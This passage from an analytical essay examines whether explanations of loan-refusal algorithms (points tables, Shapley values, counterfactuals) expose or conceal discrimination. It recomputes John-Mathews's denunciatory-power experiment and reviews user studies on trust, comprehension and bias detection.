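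$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Someone who ignores the explanation and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, and the values can't guarantee anything better.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of very simple curves, the value had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. In experiments on eight datasets, including one about credit approval, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. For linear models, all the methods give the right answer.

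*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) traces a related weakness to the linearity axiom, which is that different functions can have the same Shapley values. For example, each input had a Shapley value of 0.5 under both the original bank and its harsher version, although one applicant needed a single change and the other needed two. The paper proves a general result of this kind for three or more inputs.

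The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues assumes inputs with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't cover recorded sex. The bank can test that input without an attribution method, by changing the entry, running the model again and seeing whether the decision changes. For harder questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach on a larger scale. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that react to a small change, with no false alarms.

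### Defining correctness first

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, updated April 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, with researchers inventing an algorithm, calling its output an explanation, and looking for uses afterwards. They say researchers should first find out what users need to know, state that need as a formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers should next analyse the method mathematically and test it on artificial data for which the right answer is known, leaving qualities such as stability until last.

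The main example is an input that helps a model without predicting anything itself. Suppose women in a bank's records have two fewer years of recorded employment than men on average, because of time spent raising children, and these gaps have no effect on repayment. An accurate model might add two years to every woman's recorded employment. Removing sex would then make the predictions worse, so a deletion test would show that the model relies on it. But the model would be using sex to correct another input, not to lower women's scores. Transparent models have the same problem, because readers can see a weight without knowing what it is for.

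Haufe and colleagues therefore want a method to give importance to an input only if the input is statistically associated with the outcome. Several newer methods meet this condition under stated assumptions. The requirement is sensible for a doctor who wants to learn about a disease, but less so for a refused applicant. The bank used the model to decide her case, so she needs to know what the model did even where it was wrong about the world.

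*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as "provably correct information" that measurably helps a representative of a target group to understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. Accuracy is then a minimum requirement, and tests on people determine whether the information helps. Accuracy and testing both seem necessary. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and asked them to predict an artificial system's decisions. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the system used. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. These exploratory findings suggest that a designer can't rely on users to notice errors.

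### Several accurate explanations of one decision

Even with a perfect measure of fidelity, the bank would still have to choose among true explanations. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, point out that there is no limit to the number of possible counterfactuals, and that nobody could understand a complete account of the model and its training data. Any explanation short enough to understand leaves something out, and the bank can't use accuracy to decide what to omit.

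Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that many explanations of the same system are equally legitimate but not equally useful to everyone. In his example of a loan-risk system, a bank teller needs to know what to enter and which output to pass on, while an examiner needs to know whether the system complies with anti-discrimination law. A completely accurate explanation for one could be useless to the other. Which explanation a loan applicant should get depends on what she is entitled to find out, which is a question for the normative approach.

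Rudin's proposal comes closest to avoiding the problem, because an applicant who receives the whole points table can see every factor. This works only if the table is short, and a lender that must give the principal reasons still has to rank them. A bank with an opaque model has much more freedom. The sentence about the shorter loan is true, and loan length came first in both versions of the deletion test. The bank could therefore adopt a strict fidelity standard and keep sending that sentence.

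## An experiment on whether testing selects explanations that hide discrimination

If the bank tested several letters on people and kept the one they responded to best, it could also end up sending the refused woman only the sentence about the shorter loan. John-Mathews investigated this possibility in the survey experiment behind his account of the empirical turn. The figures below come from his 2021 preprint, and a journal published a revised version in 2022. Both versions conclude that testing on users tends to select explanations that do little to expose an unfair decision.

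### Eight versions of one refusal

In June 2020, 800 French adults from a panel run by the market research firm Kantar imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. In the scenario, they had asked for €1,500 over 26 months, had worked for five years and owned a car, and the same bank had approved one earlier application.

The participants formed eight groups of 100. Four groups read about an ordinary refusal. The other four read about a refusal in which the algorithm also considered the applicant's sex, and the list of inputs included the line "Gender: Female". This second kind of refusal was the ethical incident, a decision that breaks an ethical principle. Men in these groups had to imagine being a woman who was refused.

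Within each set of four, every group got a different explanation:

- **No explanation:** participants saw only the list of inputs and the refusal.
- **Points table:** they saw how many points each possible answer was worth, the pass mark of 210, and the applicant's total of 201.
- **Shapley values:** they saw a chart with green bars for inputs that had helped the application and red bars for inputs that had hurt it. Longer bars meant more influence.
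- **Counterfactual explanation:** they read that the bank would have approved a loan of between €3,000 and €4,000, or one for less than 12 months.

The applicant came from a well-known set of 1,000 German loan records, which date from 1973 to 1975 according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the data. John-Mathews fitted two models to these records, as he describes in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), a companion paper on the groups without an incident. He turned one, a simple additive model with whole-number weights, into the points table. He explained the other, a small neural network, with Shapley values and counterfactuals. He picked an applicant for whom a post-hoc method gave the same explanation of both models, so that the groups wouldn't react differently just because the models' decisions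 rested on different factors.

The experiment compared four outcomes: how fair participants thought the decision was, how much they trusted the algorithm, how many made negative comments, and how many wanted to contest the refusal.

### Denunciatory power

People complain about fair refusals too, so the number of complaints doesn't show whether an explanation helped anyone recognise discrimination. John-Mathews therefore looks at how much the reaction changes when the decision is an incident, and calls this change the explanation's denunciatory power. For negative comments it is

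$$D(e) = N_1(e) - N_0(e)$$

where $N_1(e)$ is the percentage of people who comment negatively after reading explanation $e$ of a sexist refusal, and $N_0(e)$ is the percentage who do so after reading the same kind of explanation of an ordinary one. The results were:

| Explanation | Sexist refusal | Ordinary refusal | Denunciatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | 51% | 35% | 16 points |
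| Shapley values | 55% | 44% | 11 points |
| Counterfactual | 38% | 39% | −1 point |

People who read the points table or the Shapley chart reacted more negatively to the sexist refusal, especially women and people with higher education. People who read the counterfactual reacted almost the same way to both refusals. This is unsurprising, because the counterfactual's two sentences were identical in both versions, and the only clue to the incident was the extra line in the list of inputs.

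### From reactions to a choice of explanation

The four groups that read about the sexist refusal gave these answers, with average ratings for fairness and trust:

| Explanation | Fairness | Trust | Negative comments | Wish to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 3.38 | 55% | 58% |
| Points table | 3.45 | 3.7 | 51% | 55% |
| Shapley values | 3.3 | 3.3 | 55% | 66% |
| Counterfactual | 3.45 | 3.7 | 38% | 37% |

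A bank that wanted as few negative comments as possible would choose the counterfactual explanation, which cut them from 55% to 38%. This is also the explanation with the least denunciatory power. John-Mathews argues that the two coincide because denunciatory power consists of negative reactions, which a firm that selects explanations by user feedback is trying to avoid.

On this argument, a bank with no wish to hide anything could get the same result by keeping the letter that scored best. He thinks the remedy is either a standard set from outside or tests that also measure denunciatory power.

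But the bank would make this choice only if it judged explanations by negative comments or by people's wish to contest the decision. The counterfactual and the points table tie on trust, and they tie on fairness too, where both score slightly below giving no explanation. A bank that asked people how well they understood the algorithm might prefer the points table, which did better on that question in John-Mathews's companion paper. The argument therefore depends on which criterion firms choose, and the experiment didn't observe any firms making that choice.

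The assumption that a lender would try to reduce complaints is plausible, since complaints cost money to handle and can attract a regulator's attention. Lenders also care about what an explanation costs to produce, whether it satisfies the law, and how much of the model it reveals. They might choose the counterfactual for some of these reasons too, but then user testing wouldn't be the cause of that choice.

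### Testing on ordinary refusals

The selection argument relies only on reactions to the sexist refusal. But a firm testing its letters doesn't normally know which of its decisions are discriminatory, so it would test the letters on whatever refusals it has. How much this matters can be calculated from John-Mathews's figures, though he doesn't do so.

Suppose a share $p$ of the refusals in the test are incidents. The expected percentage of negative comments is then

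$$N_p(e) = (1-p)\,N_0(e) + p\,N_1(e) = N_0(e) + p\,D(e)$$

For the points table this is $35 + 16p$, for Shapley values $44 + 11p$, and for the counterfactual $39 - p$. The points table gets fewer negative comments than the counterfactual when

$$35 + 16p < 39 - p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \tfrac{4}{17} \approx 24\%$$

If fewer than about a quarter of the refusals were incidents, the firm would choose the points table, even though it has the most denunciatory power of the three. In the formula, denunciatory power counts against an explanation only in proportion to the share of incidents, so when incidents are rare, the firm's choice depends almost entirely on how people react to ordinary refusals.

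This result helps only a bank willing to use a simple model, because the points table must be the rule the bank actually applies. A bank that keeps its neural network has to choose between Shapley values and the counterfactual, and the counterfactual wins whatever the share of incidents, since $39 - p$ is always lower than $44 + 11p$. For such a bank, John-Mathews's conclusion holds even if the bank tests its letters on ordinary refusals.

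Incidents also come in clusters, because one discriminatory model makes many discriminatory decisions. If a bank's model marks down every woman, and half the people it refuses are women, then $p$ could be as high as 50%. The points table would draw negative comments from 43% of people and the counterfactual from 38.5%, so the bank would choose the counterfactual. Suppose instead that a software company runs the test to choose one format for twenty banks, only one of which has a model like this. Then $p$ falls to 2.5%, and the company would choose the points table, which would draw negative comments from 35.4% of people, compared with 39% for the counterfactual.

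Testing is therefore most likely to select the less revealing letter when a bank discriminates systematically and tests on its own customers, who are the people who most need to know about the discrimination.

### The wish to contest

The results differ for the wish to contest. After reading the points table, 55% wanted to contest the sexist refusal and 39% the ordinary one, compared with 37% and 20% after reading the counterfactual. If incidents make up a share $p$ of cases, the expected percentages are $39 + 16p$ for the points table and $20 + 17p$ for the counterfactual. The percentage who want to contest is therefore 18 to 19 points lower with the counterfactual, whatever the value of $p$.

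A bank that wanted to avoid challenges would thus always choose the counterfactual. It made people less inclined to contest both fair and unfair refusals, but its denunciatory power on this measure, the difference between the two, is 17 points, about the same as the points table's 16. John-Mathews's argument conflates reducing negative reactions with reducing denunciatory power. Selecting for the first doesn't have to mean selecting for the second, because an explanation can reduce reactions to fair and unfair refusals equally.

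It doesn't follow that choosing the counterfactual would be harmless. Take 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are sexist, and assume that everyone who wants to contest does so:

| | Sexist refusals contested | Other refusals contested | Sexist share of all challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | 55 of 100 | 351 of 900 | 14% |
| Counterfactual | 37 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 17% |

With the counterfactual, the staff who review challenges would have about half as many to read, and a slightly higher proportion of them would concern real incidents. But 18 women who would have contested a sexist refusal after reading the points table would not contest it after reading the counterfactual. Denunciatory power is a difference, so it does not show this loss. A regulator would also want to know the percentage of wronged applicants who object.

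### A counterfactual that could not mention sex

John-Mathews generated counterfactuals only for the two inputs that an applicant can easily change, the loan's amount and duration. This excluded counterfactuals such as "had you been a man, the bank would have approved your application", so the results don't apply to counterfactual explanations in general.

Without the filter, a search can reveal discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they allowed the search to set race only to black or white, it changed the race of the black students in their example to white, but never the reverse. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) used the same data to produce several different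 counterfactuals for each student, which made the bias obvious, and notes that students could use such explanations to challenge a decision.

Defenders of counterfactuals can fairly say that John-Mathews blamed the method for a choice he made himself. But many designers make the same choice because they want to give people advice they can follow, so the experiment is reasonable evidence about the counterfactuals a well-meaning bank would send.

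In John-Mathews's experiment, the points table and the counterfactual differ in length, format, usefulness and the model behind them, as well as in whether they mention sex. People may have preferred the counterfactual because it was short and they could act on it. A better test of the selection argument would compare two counterfactuals of the same form, one about the length of the loan and one about sex. If the one about sex drew many more negative comments, it would be much clearer that testing was removing the disclosure of discrimination. That result seems likely, but John-Mathews's experiment can't confirm it.

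### Two points for being a woman

It is also doubtful that the sentence about sex would have been true. The companion paper describes the applicant as refused simply because she is a woman. In the preprint's appendix, however, the points table for the sexist refusal gives men 39 points and women 37. Her printed total is 201 and the pass mark is 210. Two more points wouldn't have got her the loan, so the bank would have refused a man with the same file.

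The printed total has a problem of its own. It doesn't match the table above it:

| Input | Points according to the table | Points in the printed total |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, €1,500 | 44 | 43 |
| Duration, 26 months | 9 | 9 |
| Instalments, 4% of income | 35 | 36 |
| Employment, 5 years | 41 | 42 |
| Sex, female | 37 | not included |
| Property, car | 44 | 38 |
| Earlier approvals, one | 33 | 33 |
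| **Total** | **243** | **201** |

According to the table, the applicant has 243 points and should get the loan. Every applicant would get the loan under this table, because even the worst answers add up to 211 points.

The wrong total is most likely a copying mistake. It matches the one printed for the ordinary refusal, where it is correct, and the introduction to the sexist refusal lists seven inputs but then refers to "these 6 variables". Participants may have seen a correct version. If they saw this one, some could have complained about the bank's arithmetic, though probably few checked the addition. Such complaints would raise the points table's denunciatory power for a reason unrelated to sexism.

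The small penalty for women affects the interpretation more. The table didn't show that sex had decided the case, so participants may have objected just to seeing sex among the criteria. They might have reacted much more strongly to a table in which sex made the difference between approval and refusal, like the one in the loan example. If so, the experiment underestimates how well a points table exposes serious discrimination.

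The loan records couldn't have supplied a reliable penalty for women anyway. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's original documentation labels one group of borrowers as female, but in the corrected edition the same code covers both non-single women and single men, so it can't be used to determine a borrower's sex. This doesn't invalidate the participants' reactions, since they responded to an invented case, but the 2 points are not evidence of how the German bank treated women.

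### How much groups of 100 can show

With 100 people in each group, a difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 7 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either way. The main result, a fall in negative comments from 55% to 38%, is a difference of 17 points with an interval from 3 to 31. John-Mathews reports a p-value of 0.016 for it, which means a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 16 times in 1,000 if the counterfactual had no effect.

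John-Mathews compared three explanations with no explanation on four outcomes, and this was the only one of the twelve comparisons with a p-value below 0.05. It would be fairly good evidence if it were the only comparison, but if none of the explanations had any effect and the twelve comparisons were independent, there would be roughly an 18% chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.016. That figure is only a rough guide, because the same people answered all the questions, so the comparisons aren't really independent.

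The evidence on denunciatory power is weaker still. The estimate for the points table is 16 points, with an interval from about 2 to 30, and the estimate for the counterfactual is −1, with an interval from about −14 to 12. A researcher who wants to claim that the two effects differ has to test the difference between them, because it isn't enough that only one interval excludes zero. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) shows why inferring a difference this way is a mistake, and reports that 79 of the 157 neuroscience articles that had occasion to compare two effects made it at least once.

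Here that difference is 17 points, with a standard error of about 10 and an interval from −2 to 36. This is some evidence that the points table exposes sexism better than this counterfactual does, but the two could be equally good. If the true difference is 17 points, an experiment with about 260 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

John-Mathews's companion paper describes the sexist version as a repeat of the study with 400 more people, which suggests that he recruited the two halves separately. If so, he didn't randomly assign participants to read about a sexist or an ordinary refusal, and part of the denunciatory power could reflect differences between the two samples. This wouldn't affect the comparison of 55% with 38%, because both groups read about the sexist refusal.

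The 24% threshold is the least certain number. It depends on the points table's lead of 4 percentage points among people who read about an ordinary refusal (35% against 39%), and the interval for that lead runs from −9 to 17. So the counterfactual could easily be the better-received explanation even when there are no incidents. A firm would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 percentage points. In smaller tests, the firm's choice of letter would often depend on chance.

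The figures on the wish to contest need even more caution, because their p-values are too high for groups of 100. If 58 of 100 people in one group and 37 of 100 in another wanted to contest the refusal, the p-value would be about 0.002. The preprint reports 0.1, which would fit groups of about 30. Its other two p-values for this outcome are also too high. Either only some of the participants answered the question or the p-values are wrong. With 30 people in each group, a denunciatory power of 16 or 17 points would have a standard error of about 12, so neither explanation's figure would differ significantly from zero.

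## Whether approval, understanding and detection of unfairness go together

John-Mathews's experiment casts doubt on whether a bank can find the refusal letter that best exposes discrimination by testing its letters only for trust or satisfaction, which are easy to measure. That would work if people approved of explanations because they understood them, and if anyone who understood an explanation of an unfair decision noticed the unfairness. The experiment recorded how people reacted to a refusal, not how well they understood it, but several other studies measured approval alongside understanding, or alongside people's ability to notice that a model was biased.

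### Feeling informed and being informed

In his companion study, John-Mathews gave 400 people the ordinary refusal, in which the algorithm didn't use sex, with one of the three explanations or none. They first rated from 1 to 7 how far they understood the algorithm, knew how to change their application to get the loan, and could predict the result of a different application. These ratings are the perceived measures. People then answered two multiple-choice questions on each topic, which gave a tested measure from 0 to 2. In the table of average scores, the perceived score comes first and the tested score second:

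| Explanation | Understanding the algorithm | Knowing what to change | Predicting other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06 / 1.06 | 3.97 / 0.49 | 3.93 / 0.78 |
| Points table | 4.90 / 1.36 | 4.84 / 1.36 | 5.02 / 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 4.45 / 1.52 | 4.46 / 0.55 | 4.31 / 0.80 |
| Counterfactual | 3.98 / 1.16 | 4.86 / 1.05 | 4.36 / 0.56 |

People who saw the Shapley chart felt much surer of how to improve their application than people who saw no explanation, but they answered hardly any more questions correctly. The chart showed which inputs had hurt the application, but not how different values would have changed the result. The counterfactual made people more confident at predicting other cases but less accurate. John-Mathews suggests that it drew their attention to the loan's amount and duration and away from everything else.

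A bank would also choose different explanations depending on whether it relied on people's ratings or their test results. People found the points table easiest to understand, but those who saw the Shapley chart answered more questions about the algorithm correctly. People found the points table and the counterfactual equally useful for knowing what to change, but those who saw the points table did clearly better on the test.

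Some of these differences depend on whether an explanation happened to contain the answers. The correct answers about what to change, €3,500 and 8 months, fell within the ranges the counterfactual named, but its readers still got only about half of these questions right. The questions about other cases concerned the applicant's property and earlier loans, which the counterfactual didn't mention.

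The fall from 0.78 to 0.56 needs particular caution. People could answer "I don't know", which scored the same as a wrong answer, and the paper doesn't report the two separately. Someone who has learned that they can't predict the algorithm is in a better position than someone who confidently predicts it wrongly. The fall also has a p-value of 0.02, which is weak evidence when the study made 18 such comparisons.

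These 400 people appear to be the half of John-Mathews's larger study who read about an ordinary refusal, so the two papers aren't independent evidence, but their figures can be combined. The companion paper doesn't report its trust results. In the larger study, the points table, Shapley values and counterfactual got almost the same average trust after an ordinary refusal (3.7, 3.7 and 3.6), although readers' scores when tested on what to change ranged from 0.55 to 1.36. People who read the counterfactual were the least inclined to contest the refusal but also the worst at predicting other cases, so a bank would be wrong to take their silence as a sign of understanding.

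### People who understood a biased model trusted it less

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues tested 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw seven loan scenarios, with a chart explaining each recommendation. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One scenario compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got opposite recommendations.

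The tests of comprehension asked whether the model would approve the applicant, which input mattered most, and which inputs pushed the model towards its answer. People also rated their trust in the model and answered four questions about bias. In the first part of the study, 438 people saw one of six charts based on five existing tools:

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
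| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, waterfall layout | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, force layout | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The first four charts show how much each input contributed. Ceteris-Paribus profiles plot how the prediction would change if one input changed, and Anchors gives an if–then rule. People understood these last two least and, when using them, saw the least bias and trusted the model most. The comparison is a little unfair to Ceteris-Paribus profiles, because the test asked people to rank inputs by importance, which the profiles were not designed to show.

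Across individuals, comprehension and trust had a correlation of −0.28. To find out why, Kaufman and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two things runs through a third, here perceived bias. It has two steps:

1. Predict perceived bias from comprehension. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias.
2. Predict trust from both. Among people with the same comprehension, each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Among people who perceived the same amount of bias, comprehension made no significant difference (0.05).

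Multiplying the two effects gives the part that runs through perceived bias:

$$0.27 \times (-2.35) \approx -0.63$$

So someone who scored 10 points higher on comprehension would trust the model about 6 points less, because they would see more bias in it. Understanding made people suspicious of this particular model, with good reason, rather than of models in general.

A mediation analysis can't establish which came first, however. People who already distrusted the model may have looked harder for bias and understood the charts better as a result. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with another 380 people, changing one thing at a time. They give the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium:

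| What changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceteris-Paribus charts showed exact values for each input's effect | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| The model became fairer | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| The chart made the same bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the second experiment, Kaufman and colleagues retrained the model to approve similar proportions of men and women, and of younger and older people. People then trusted the model more, and for the right reason, since it was now fairer. This is the best evidence in favour of testing for trust, because it suggests that people trust a fair model more than an unfair one when the chart is clear enough.

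In the third experiment, one group saw a simplified chart, and the other saw a chart that also opened Ceteris-Paribus graphs when people moved the mouse over an input. The more complicated chart raised trust by nearly half as much as making the model fairer had, although the model was just as biased. A bank that measured only trust therefore couldn't tell whether it had reduced the discrimination or made it harder to see.

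That third result is less certain than it looks. With about 76 people in each group, an effect of 0.20 would normally have a p-value of around 0.2, but the paper reports one below 0.001. The analysis probably counted each person's seven answers as if they came from seven different people, which would make the p-value too small. The effects of 0.68 on comprehension and 0.44 on trust are large enough to remain significant after correcting for this, but the small ones may not be.

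Perceived bias is also an imperfect measure of detection. Some participants called the fairer model discriminatory just because it listed sex and age as inputs, and all 19 non-binary participants considered both models discriminatory. Participants also trusted the model far more (an effect of 1.26) and saw much less bias in it when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it shouldn't. Applicants who are refused a loan often disagree with the decision, so they may distrust a fair model.

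Kaufman and colleagues compared how well people thought they understood the model with how well they did on the test, and found a correlation of only 0.33. If both scores followed a bell curve, then in a random pair of participants, the one who thought they understood the model better would also score higher on the test about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Irrelevant detail

An explanation can also earn trust without helping anyone understand the model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. This is right for 93.7% of the people in its data, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right for 94.8%.

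In the study, 83 people in three groups judged whether each of eight candidates would pass an exam. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. The second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The third group saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. Everything in these displays was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. The profiles of similar candidates helped to conceal this, because they gave those candidates' real exam results and not the model's predictions.

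People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. Their average satisfaction with the explanation was 34.2, compared with 26.4. They also trusted the model more than the group with the least detail did (25.3 against 16.8). Of their misjudgments of candidates, 89.3% followed a mistaken prediction by the model, compared with 75.3% in the other groups.

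The evidence on perceived fairness is less clear. Ratings of gender bias, bias in general and overall ethics didn't differ significantly between the groups. Ratings of fairness across races did differ significantly, rising from 3.9 out of 7 with the least detail to 4.8 in both other groups, but a p-value of 0.035 isn't strong evidence when it comes from one of four tests. The other three averages also moved slightly towards "fair". With 27 or 28 people per group, a study has only about a 45% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, so people's views of the model's fairness may well have improved too.

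In open-ended comments, 12 of the 28 people given the least detail mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups given more. Nobody worked out the model's rule, and only three people came close. No group saw an explanation that revealed the rule, so the study can't show how many people would have recognised the discrimination if they had. It does show that trust, satisfaction and agreement can all rise when people have learned nothing that would justify the increase.

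Even a clear rise in perceived fairness would be hard to interpret. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate systems that predict cancer in patients of two races. Participants preferred a system that was equally accurate for both races when they had no information about how well a model could do for each race separately, or learned that it could do equally well for both. When they learned that models trained on each race separately had differed in accuracy, they often considered it fairer to preserve the difference, though they accepted it less if they blamed unbalanced data.

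The study recruited mainly among engineering students and people interested in data science, and its question was about accuracy rather than refusals. Still, the results suggest that a bank might get better fairness ratings by adding that women with long loans default more often, which readers might wrongly accept as a legitimate reason for the difference.

### Noticing bias and correcting it

Some studies test whether explanations help people who make decisions with a biased model. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, after seeing the prediction of a model biased against women. Some participants saw profiles that listed the applicant's gender, while others saw profiles that listed the university instead of gender, and the model marked down graduates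 of women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how each input had affected the prediction.

Participants judged ten applicants before the study mentioned fairness. The charts helped them notice the bias when gender was an input, but not when the model used university as a proxy. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted more of the biased predictions, so their decisions became less fair. The people who noticed the gender bias had the information they needed to correct it, but as a group they still moved closer to the model.

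The participants then learned that the model treated men and women unequally, and some also learned which universities were strongly associated with women, before they all judged ten more applicants. For the model that used university, people told about both the bias and the link between university and gender became more aware of the unfairness and predicted repayment for more of the women. Telling people about the bias alone also worked if they had the charts. This supports the view that people need a proxy explained to them before they can recognise it. It also counts against the claim that explanations always hide discrimination, since a chart that did little alone became useful once people knew what to look for.

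An explanation that makes people suspicious doesn't necessarily make their decisions fairer. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier study by Schoeffer and colleagues in which highlighting protected inputs, such as gender, lowered people's ratings of the system's fairness. People who rated it as less fair also overruled it more often, including when this made the outcome less fair. Goyal and colleagues also describe a study by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, even after the model's predictions and explanations were no longer shown.

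Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people to grant or deny parole on their own, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The researchers invented both the recommendations and the charts to control how much bias people saw. They calculated the gap between each person's accuracy on men and on women, and did the same for race. The average gap for sex fell from 24 points unaided to 17 with the AI and 11 with the bias chart. For race it fell from 27 to 17 to 11.

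This result is weak evidence that explanations can reduce unfairness, because the gap depends heavily on how many decisions each person made, which was 8 alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Someone who treats men and women exactly alike and is right 60% of the time, about the average in all three conditions, might easily be right about three of four men and two of four women, a gap of 25 points. For such a person, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps follow this pattern closely.

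Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation before the study and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. The calculation above suggests otherwise, so the falling gaps aren't good evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. The study also reports that people's decisions to deny parole were correct more often with the charts (63%) than without them (45%). The 45% figure is suspiciously low. Half the candidates reoffended, so anyone who was right more than half the time overall, as the average participant was, must also have been right in more than half of their denials. The analysis may have counted people who denied nobody as 0% correct, and denying nobody would be most common among people who made only eight decisions.

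On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the task's usability at 75.8 without the AI, 72.8 with its recommendations and 65.2 with the bias chart. With the chart, they correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, so it did inform many of them. The version with the chart was the only one that showed any bias, but a firm that chose its display by usability would have rejected it.

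### Relying on a system that is usually right

Trust is a more useful measure when the system deserves it. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI. Each person saw importance scores for the inputs, ordinary counterfactuals, counterfactuals that gave a range of values instead of a single one, or no explanation. Those who saw ranges made better estimates than those who saw no explanation, and more often chose the AI's estimate over their own when given the choice. This was usually sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own.

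In this study, one kind of explanation improved both performance and trust, as supporters of user testing would hope. But its advantage over the other two kinds wasn't statistically significant, and the increase in reliance disappeared when three of the ten facts about each house were hidden. No explanation made people significantly better at predicting the AI's answers, so they got better at using those answers without a measurable gain in understanding the AI. The study didn't test whether people would have noticed if the AI had been biased.

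Researchers can check whether trust is deserved by measuring appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which isn't a significant difference. The improvement therefore came from people following correct advice more often. If a model were right about most applicants and wrong about a minority, the overall reliance score could rise without helping that minority.

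*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a better result from question answering, where people decided when to rely on AI companions. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased what the paper calls appropriate switching by 12%, possibly because people could check the evidence against the question. A woman refused a loan can't check a message about its length in the same way, because she can't see what happened to men who asked for the same loan.

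### Which measures can stand in for which

Trust is not a reliable measure of understanding, since better understanding lowered trust in a biased model and should raise it in a fair one. To interpret a trust score, the bank would first have to know whether its model was fair. Satisfaction is also an unreliable measure of understanding, because people were more satisfied with irrelevant charts than without them. In Correll and colleagues' study, agreement with the model changed in the same direction as trust, so each may be a reasonable guide to the other, but neither shows whether people were right to agree.

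Asking people whether they understand something is a weak substitute for testing whether they do. It may be enough to rule out a letter that nearly everyone finds baffling, but not to choose between two letters that people find clear.

Testing people's understanding comes closest to measuring whether they can detect unfairness, provided the questions are the right ones. For the refused loan, the bank would have to ask readers whether a man with the same file would have been approved, not just what the applicant could change. It would also have to ask people who read a fair refusal, because some people suspect discrimination whatever they read.

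Detecting unfairness does not guarantee a fairer outcome, either. Goyal and colleagues' participants noticed the gender bias and still followed the model. But they were deciding about other people. An applicant who discovers that the bank held her sex against her has much more reason to act, though none of these studies followed real applicants to see whether they did.

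## Whether to repair user testing or set the standard from outside

John-Mathews proposes two remedies for the tendency of user testing to favour unrevealing explanations. Under the first, developers would still choose explanations by their effects on people, but one of the effects they look for would be denunciatory power, the ability to help people notice unfairness. To test for this, a bank would have to try its letters on decisions it knows to be unfair. Under the second, developers would stop using user feedback to define a good explanation. Regulators, standards bodies or ethics committees would set the definition, and auditors would check systems against it. He presents the two as possible futures for the field and doesn't choose between them.

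### Planting incidents in the test

To repair user testing, a developer would repeat John-Mathews's experiment on its own explanations. It would make up unfair decisions and compare how a wide range of readers react to those and to ordinary refusals.

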